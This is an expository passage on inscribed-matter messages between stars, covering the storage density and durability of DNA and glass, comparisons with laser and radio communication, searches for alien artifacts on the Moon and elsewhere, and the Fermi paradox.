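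Experimenters have exceeded the density assumed in the main 2004 example, 10²² bits per kilogram, about thirtyfold, but only with tiny amounts of data. At the record density, a 19-kilobyte file weighs less than a millionth of a nanogram. Gimpel and colleagues estimate that synthesis for their more accurate method costs 14 dollars per kilobyte. At that price, Voyager's 10⁹ bits would cost about 1.75 million dollars. Cheaper synthesis makes more errors, and they reached only 13 exabytes per gram with it. *DNA-MGC+* (Khabbaz, Mateos and colleagues, 2026) reports 57 exabytes per gram under similarly error-prone conditions, but in a simulation. Their laboratory test used a 24-kilobyte file and measured how many reads they needed to recover the data.

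Glass stores far less data per kilogram but in much larger amounts. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, which Microsoft's Project Silica team published in *Nature* in February 2026, reports a capacity of 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers for a plate 120 millimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. A plate of that size weighs about 63 grams, so its capacity is 6×10¹⁴ bits per kilogram. One laser beam writes 25.6 megabits per second and would need about 17 days to fill the plate.

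Writing the glass with a laser takes a measured 10⁻⁸ joules per bit, far more than the 6×10⁻¹⁹ joules Rose and Wright had estimated from bacteria. Launching the glass at 300 kilometres per second takes about 7×10⁻⁵ joules per bit, so writing is still a small part of the total. But if writing to a denser medium, at 10²² bits per kilogram, also took 10⁻⁸ joules per bit, it would use about 2,000 times as much energy as the launch, although radio over 10,000 light years would still need about 4×10¹² times more.

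### Ten million years

In the main example, the message takes ten million years to travel 10,000 light years. Voyager has been in flight for 49 years, about 1/200,000 of that time. Everything else known about storage over such long periods comes from old remains on Earth, accelerated tests and calculation.

How long DNA lasts depends heavily on temperature. Estimates at room temperature range from about 50 years to centuries, depending on how the DNA is stored. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* cites a study of 158 dated fossils that found a half-life of 521 years in bone at about 13 °C. Ten million years is about 19,000 such half-lives, so no DNA would be left. The same paper reports that in Arctic ice at about −23 °C, more than 80 per cent was readable after 80,000 years. If exactly 80 per cent survived and the decay was exponential, the half-life there is about 250,000 years, and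 roughly one part in 10¹² would remain after ten million years. This calculation extends to 125 times the observed period. It may also overestimate DNA's durability, because the underlying study surveyed microbes in a Greenland ice core, including how many were still viable, and living cells repair their DNA.

Interstellar space is far colder than either, which should nearly stop this chemical decay and leave radiation as the limit on survival. Hardy microbes such as *Deinococcus radiodurans* withstand a dose of 1,000 grays, while a few grays can kill a person. The benchmark paper lists this bacterium among spores, but it does not form them. Hippke, Leyland and Learned reviewed such radiation data and report that a millionth of a microbial population would survive a million years behind a centimetre or so of shielding. Experimenters can measure the dose, but the million years is a calculation.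 At the same rate of loss, one cell in 10⁶⁰ would be left after ten million years. Readers could still piece a text together from fragments of many dead copies.

A probe also has to seal in its DNA, because vacuum damages exposed DNA within decades. Allowing for these hazards, Hippke, Leyland and Learned estimate that DNA aboard a well-designed probe, without repair or thick rock shielding, has a half-life of 10⁵ to 10⁶ years. The ten-million-year trip would therefore last between 10 and 100 half-lives. If the half-life refers to whole strands, about one in a thousand is intact after 10 half-lives, so a sender could pack a thousand times as many copies and still have a large energy advantage. After 100 half-lives, the sender would need to have started with more than 100,000 tonnes of DNA to have one intact copy of a single 126-letter strand.

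The sender could also fly faster. Launch energy per kilogram grows as v², while the number of copies needed doubles with every half-life h, so the total energy is proportional to

v²·2^(D/vh),

with the distance D in light years, h in years and v as a fraction of the speed of light. This is lowest when the trip lasts 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, half-lives, and the sender then needs about 7.4 times as much DNA as without decay. For a half-life of a million years the best speed is 0.0035c, and the energy is about 90 times that of a message that does not decay and travels at 0.001c. For 100,000 years the best speed is 0.035c and the factor is about 9,000. At the demonstrated density of DNA, that still leaves a ratio of 2×10¹³, but only for an object that does not brake. The 2004 rocket, with its specific impulse of 20,000 seconds, would multiply the launch mass by about 10²³ at that speed. A fusion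 rocket with a specific impulse of a million seconds would multiply it by only 2.9, if anyone could build one.

Storage in glass does not depend on the chemistry of DNA. The Silica paper infers from accelerated ageing that data in borosilicate glass would last more than 10,000 years. Project Silica (2026) describes the method as optical measurement combined with Arrhenius extrapolation, which involves heating the material, measuring how much faster the marks fade, and calculating the rate at ordinary temperature. Even a year-long test would have to be extrapolated ten-thousandfold to reach 10,000 years, and the interstellar trip is a thousand times longer than that. Cold would help preserve the marks too, but heating cannot show what cosmic rays would do to them over that time.

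### Better detectors for light

Laser communication, the competing technology, has also improved. The laser benchmark assumed one bit per received photon, and in January 2025 Dacha and colleagues reported 14.5. They divided time into frames of about two million slots, each 400 trillionths of a second long, and sent one faint pulse per frame. The pulse's position encodes 21 bits. Most frames arrive empty, and an error-correcting code recovers the missing data. The signal passed through attenuators that transmitted about one part in 560 million of the light to a superconducting detector, which registered 81.5 per cent of arriving photons.

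At the experiment's wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, this record would reduce the break-even aperture for a 0.1c probe over 1.3 parsecs from 4 kilometres to about 2 kilometres. But the experiment had very little background light, whereas a signal from a transmitter near a star would have to be detected against the star's light. The link also carried only about 1,700 bits per second at its most efficient setting.

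The benchmark assumes a storage density of 10²⁶ bits per kilogram, nearly 300 times the DNA record. That is a larger gap from demonstrated performance than its detector had. With demonstrated values for both density and detection, the break-even aperture drops to about 500 metres. On present evidence, fast probes to nearby stars therefore look less attractive than the benchmark suggests, but slow journeys over thousands of light years keep a wide advantage over radio.

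### The Beresheet archive

The Israeli lander Beresheet, launched in February 2019, carried a more recent inscribed archive to the Moon. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to preserve human knowledge in space, made the archive as a stack of 25 nickel discs, each 40 micrometres thick and as wide as a DVD. The upper discs hold tiny images of pages, readable with a microscope, that include instructions for decoding the digital data on the discs below.

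The stack weighs about 100 grams and holds roughly 100 gigabytes, or 8×10¹² bits per kilogram, a little more than an ordinary DVD. Including the mass of the whole 585-kilogram lander reduces this to about 10⁹ bits per kilogram, a thousand times Voyager's figure. Beresheet crashed on 11 April 2019 while trying to land. The foundation believes the discs probably survived, but nobody has recovered them.

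## Searches for artifacts and the Fermi paradox

A week before Beresheet crashed, Brown University (2019), where Rose then worked, published Rose's comments on the archive aboard the spacecraft. Rose said that if energy is a proxy for difficulty, our first discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be an artifact than a radio signal. The 2004 paper had been more cautious. Its closing remark, quoted in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026), was that a careful look around the solar system might have as good a chance of success as pointing telescopes at other stars.

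### Where a message might lie

The energy ratio alone doesn't justify searching the solar system. A civilization must also have existed within range, preferred a message that took little energy to a fast one, and sent it to the Sun among other stars, and the object must still be recognisable. Such a search is attractive because it covers so much time. Crawford takes an optimistic case in which one technological species arises in the Galaxy every year and lasts a thousand years. About a thousand then exist at any moment, the nearest of them probably several thousand light years away, where radio searches could easily have missed it. But some 10 billion have existed over the Galaxy's history. The signals of nearly all of them, if they sent any, passed the Earth long ago, whereas an object they left here might still be here. One of the main uses of inscribed matter listed in *Benchmarking inscribed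 matter probes* is to place an object in a planetary system for a civilization that arises there later.

According to *Astronomy*, Rose and Wright suggested looking on airless moons and at Lagrange points, the five positions where an object can keep pace with two larger bodies such as the Earth and the Moon. An airless moon has no weather to wear away what lands on it. Lagrange points are easier to search, but they are poor places to leave something unattended. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, point out that the pressure of sunlight would push an object 1 to 10 metres across out of such an orbit unless it had an engine. Sunlight would affect a dense ball of rock much less than a light probe, but the Sun's gravity also disturbs orbits around the Earth-Moon points, so a message that may have to wait billions of years needs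 to be on solid ground.

Comets have solid surfaces, but they are poor places to leave an archive. Each time a comet nears the Sun, ice evaporates from its surface and carries away dust and rock, so anything left there would eventually be carried off too. The escaping gas also pushes weakly on the comet, making it drift from its predicted orbit (Lazio 2026, *Technosignatures in the Solar System*). The sender therefore could not predict where the archive would end up.

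The object must slow down before it lands, wherever that is. Lazio calculates that 10 kilograms arriving at 50 kilometres per second would carry the energy of about 3 tonnes of TNT and would just make a crater. The 340-tonne ball of rock from the 2004 calculation, arriving at 300 kilometres per second, would carry the energy of nearly 4 megatons of TNT.

### The searches so far

*Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) counts only a handful of searches for technology within the solar system. Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes made two of them by photographing the Earth-Moon Lagrange points. In their 1980 paper, they reported finding nothing down to about magnitude 14 at the two points that form equilateral triangles with the Earth and the Moon. For their 1983 paper, they searched all five points and again found nothing. They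 reached magnitudes 17 to 19 at the two triangular points and the one on the far side of the Earth from the Moon, but only 10 to 18 at the two near the Moon.

A fully lit ball of dark rock 6 metres across, the size of the 2004 shield, would be about magnitude 16 at the Moon's distance, according to the standard formula for asteroid brightness. The later search should therefore have detected one at three of the five points, while the earlier search would have missed it. But an unpowered message would probably have drifted away long before anyone took the photographs.

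An object on the Moon itself would stay put, but there is far more ground to examine. The best images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show details half a metre across, and at that resolution the whole surface comes to about 150 trillion pixels. (Lazio gives 72 trillion, having divided the area by 0.5 square metres per pixel instead of 0.25.) In 2024, Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen searched for unusual features with a variational autoencoder, a program that learns to compress images and rebuild them. Such a program models ordinary terrain easily, so unusual features stand out. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, report that it picked out the Apollo 17 lander, recent impacts and volcanic pits without any labelled examples to learn from. They add that nobody has yet found even a candidate for an alien artifact on any surface, or used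 the images to set an upper limit on how many there could be.

They propose using two programs to search more than two million images of the Moon and 92,000 of Mars, the sharpest of which resolve 30 centimetres per pixel. One program would look for anything unusual. The other would train on satellite pictures of old human works, such as the Ziggurat of Ur and Inca terraces, as archaeologists already do to find ruins. Training on ruins suits a search for inhabitants better than a search for messages, because sending an object to a place leaves no buildings or terraces there. The shielded message described in 2004 would be especially hard to pick out, because it would be only about twelve pixels wide in the best lunar images and its rock exterior would look like a boulder. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu raise the same difficulty for a 10-metre satellite and suggest also checking for odd temperatures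 or minerals.

Estimates of how long an artifact would remain recognisable also differ. Henrique and colleagues cite up to hundreds of millions of years, while Lazio thinks recognition might be quite difficult after one million. How long an artifact lasts depends largely on its size. Pinault and colleagues use a formula for the Moon in which small impacts churn the soil to a depth of about 2 centimetres in a million years and 60 centimetres in a billion. A quarry could survive this churning, unlike a stack of thin discs such as Beresheet's.

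Astronomers have also recognised three objects from other stars passing through the solar system. In December 2017, the radio search Breakthrough Listen pointed the Green Bank Telescope at the first of them, 'Oumuamua. It found no signal, although it could have detected a transmitter as weak as about a tenth of a watt. A radio search cannot find inscribed matter, which transmits nothing. Lazio adds that an inert probe would follow much the same path as a comet, so astronomers would have to identify it by its spectrum or shape.

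A spectrum can be enough to show that an object is artificial. In 2020, astronomers classified an object called 2020 SO as an asteroid, but it was moving suspiciously slowly relative to the Earth. Its infrared spectrum then matched that of a Centaur rocket stage, probably the one that launched the Surveyor 2 Moon probe in 1966. Lazio remarks that without the odd orbit, astronomers might never have had a reason to take the spectrum. Spectra take a lot of telescope time, and the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should bring the number of known main-belt asteroids above a million. A reflective sail a kilometre across at Jupiter's distance would be easy to detect but very hard to tell from an asteroid.

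### How much remains unsearched

Lazio tried to falsify the hypothesis that at least one alien object is in the solar system today, but could not. The table gives Lazio's figures for the finest detail in existing images.

| Body | Finest detail |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 m over part of the surface, 100 m everywhere |
| Mars | 1 m over about 1 per cent of the surface, 100 m everywhere |
| Europa and Ganymede | about 10 m at best |
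| Venus | 120 to 300 m |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Saturn's moons | about 1 km or somewhat better |
| Neptune's moon Triton | 3 km over a third of the surface |
| Uranus's moons | 10 km or more over part of the surface |

Most asteroids and comets have never been photographed by a spacecraft, so existing images could show a 6-metre object only on part of the Moon and 1% of Mars.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu turned coverage into a probability. Let f be the share of a region that people have searched finely enough to find an object 1 to 10 metres across. If the odds that the region held one were even beforehand, and the search found nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

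P(nothing there) = 1/(2 − f).

For the Earth, they estimated f to be at least 0.7, which makes the probability at least about 0.75. For the Moon, they estimated f to be at most 0.5, which makes the probability at most about 0.65. Their upper limits on f were 0.1 for Mars and 0.001 for the asteroid belt and beyond, so the probability for these regions stays close to its starting value of one half.

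Lunar coverage has improved since 2011, but the formula counts ground as searched once somebody has images of it, even if nobody could recognise a message in them. The even starting odds are also arbitrary. Someone who starts at a thousand to one against an artifact will end with almost the same odds whatever f is. The calculation is most useful as a measure of how little the searches should change anyone's estimate of the odds.

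Radio searchers have had far more resources than those looking for artifacts. Cowing (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, describes a $100 million commitment over ten years, surveys of thousands of nearby stars, more than 1.2 million pointings of the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa since 2022, and about 31 petabytes of stored data. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2026) observe in *A cost-effective search for extraterrestrial probes in the Solar system* that searches for artifacts in the solar system have received relatively little formal scientific interest. Radio astronomers can also state what they have ruled out, as Margot did for continuous beacons.

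### A cubic metre of lunar soil

Pinault and colleagues propose using dust to set such a limit. Their paper, which the *International Journal of Astrobiology* accepted on 2 November 2026, builds on a suggestion Arkhipov made in the 1990s. Any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and its star's light can blow the finest particles into interstellar space. Some would drift into the solar system and settle on the Moon, even if no one aimed them there.

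Their main calculation concerns grains from the break-up of enormous swarms of energy-collecting structures built around other stars. Each grain is 0.3 micrometres in radius and weighs about 3.4×10⁻¹⁶ kilograms. They assume the grains survive for 100 million years between the stars, where drag slows them to the speed of the surrounding gas. Grains that hit the Moon at more than about 5 kilometres per second mostly melt or vaporise. But sunlight cancels about 70 per cent of the Sun's gravity for grains of this size, so a few arrive more slowly, roughly one in 300 at best and one in 5,000 at worst. Small impacts then mix them into the top metre or so of soil. A column one metre square and one metre deep should therefore hold most of what has landed there in 4 billion years, which they cautiously count as 3.5 billion years' worth.

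If such a column contains N recognisable grains on average, the chance of finding none in it is e^(−N), which is 5 per cent when N is 3. An empty cubic metre would therefore exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, any level of debris expected to leave three or more grains. By the steps above, three grains correspond to 5×10²³ kilograms of durable artificial dust per star over 10 billion years, or about 0.1 Earth masses. Finding none would mean that Sun-like stars do not typically shed more than that.

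The limit depends on several assumptions. "Sun-like" means stars of 1 to 1.25 solar masses, about 1 per cent of all stars, because fainter ones cannot expel grains of this size and heavier ones burn out too soon. The limit also assumes that searchers would recognise every artificial grain. If they recognised one in a hundred, it would rise to about 10 Earth masses. And if fewer than about one in 10,000 of these stars ever released such dust, and it stayed within about 300 light years of its source, the Sun might never have passed through any. In that case, finding no artificial grains would not limit how much dust each star could have released.

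Only industry on a planetary scale could come near the limit of 0.1 Earth masses. Humanity has sent an average of about 100 kilograms of hardware a year out of the solar system, and at that rate would take 6×10²¹ years to reach it. Searching the lunar soil is also far beyond current laboratory practice. A cubic metre of it weighs about 1.5 tonnes, and researchers would have to examine all of it for three specks, each smaller than a bacterium. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms in total, and technicians now prepare lunar soil for electron microscopes a few milligrams at a time. Pinault and colleagues expect automated microscopes and image-recognition software to do most of the sorting, and suggest starting with a tenth of a cubic metre.

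This limit does not apply to inscribed matter, because somebody sends it on purpose. The amount on the Moon would depend on how often senders visit, how much they bring and where they put it, rather than on how much dust all the stars shed and how it drifts. Pinault and colleagues therefore treat delivery separately. To leave an average of three grains of 1 micrometre radius under every square metre of the Moon, a sender would need only about 1.4 kilograms, spread evenly and set down gently. At the 2004 density of 10²² bits per kilogram, each grain could hold about 16 megabytes. If the sender put the grains in a single patch of 100 square kilometres instead, 4 milligrams would give the same number per square metre. But the patch would cover less than three millionths of the Moon, and searchers with no hint of its position would have to sample about 380,000 places to have a good chance of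 hitting it.

An empty cubic metre would therefore be some evidence about senders who scatter their messages evenly, but almost none about senders who leave them in one spot. Even if messages were scattered evenly, it could not rule out fewer than about three visits in 4 billion years, since there may have been none. Nobody has reported an artificial grain of non-human origin, and Pinault and colleagues present their paper as a plan for a search.

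### Silence, absence and messages in bottles

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. The Fermi paradox is that spreading through the Galaxy seems easy, yet we see no sign that anyone has done it. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded that we are alone. They reasoned that a single expanding civilization could reach every star in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age, particularly with probes that build copies of themselves, yet nobody is here.

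Vidal and colleagues note that a traveller moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in a million years, and so could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. But a ship flying straight through the disc would pass within a light year of only about a thousand of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars, and 4,500 crossings would cover only a few million. To reach every star, the travellers or their machines would have to multiply.

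A civilization could send inscribed matter throughout the Galaxy without settling other star systems or building self-reproducing machines. By the corrected figures for broadcasting, sending a shielded package to each of 1.1×10¹¹ stars would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 21 seconds. Even at 0.001c, a package could cross the Galaxy in 100 million years, about 2% of the Earth's age. This possibility helps explain why radio searches have detected no signals, but it makes a solar system without alien artifacts harder to explain.

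The blurb for *Nature*'s cover story, which Rose reproduces on the project page, calls the proposal a "message-in-a-bottle idea". If most senders use inscribed objects instead of radio, we should expect radio silence however many senders there have been. But durable artifacts accumulate. In Crawford's optimistic case, about 4.5 billion civilizations have arisen since the solar system formed. If only one in 100 million of them had sent a package to every star, about 45 packages would have reached the solar system.

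If a search could find every such package and found none, the reasoning used for the lunar soil would imply that fewer than three should have arrived, and so that fewer than one civilization in 1.5 billion sends them. No radio search could set such a limit, because it samples only the civilizations whose signals are passing us now. If the search could find only one package in a thousand, the limit would weaken to one in 1.5 million. The limit also depends on Crawford's birth rate, which may be far too high. The search constrains only the number of civilizations multiplied by the share that send packages, so if very few civilizations have ever existed, finding no packages reveals little about that share.

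Vidal and colleagues call Hart and Tipler's argument flawed because people have barely looked for probes or traces of visits. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) also argues that we can hardly rule out artifacts in the solar system. It adds that if we found one, we should consider whether an earlier species from the Earth or a neighbouring planet had made it. Hart does have one strong piece of evidence. As Crawford puts it, nobody can have taken over the Earth for their own purposes, or we would not be here with our own evolutionary history intact. This counts heavily against settlers having come here, but it is not evidence against a few tonnes of inscribed rock having landed on the Moon two billion years ago.

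The paradox also goes away if civilizations never spread or send anything beyond their own stars, but then so does most of the reason to search for artifacts here. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) points out that the case for artifact searches rests on the same assumption as the paradox, that technological life will eventually explore the Galaxy.

Crawford sees only two plausible answers: either technological species have been very rare, or they are deliberately hiding from us (the zoo hypothesis). A thorough search that found nothing would be evidence against senders who want their messages found, but not against a civilization that is hiding. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu set deliberate concealment aside as untestable. Crawford thinks dust might provide a test, since a civilization that kept its ships and messages away from the Earth might still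 be unable to stop its finest debris from drifting in.
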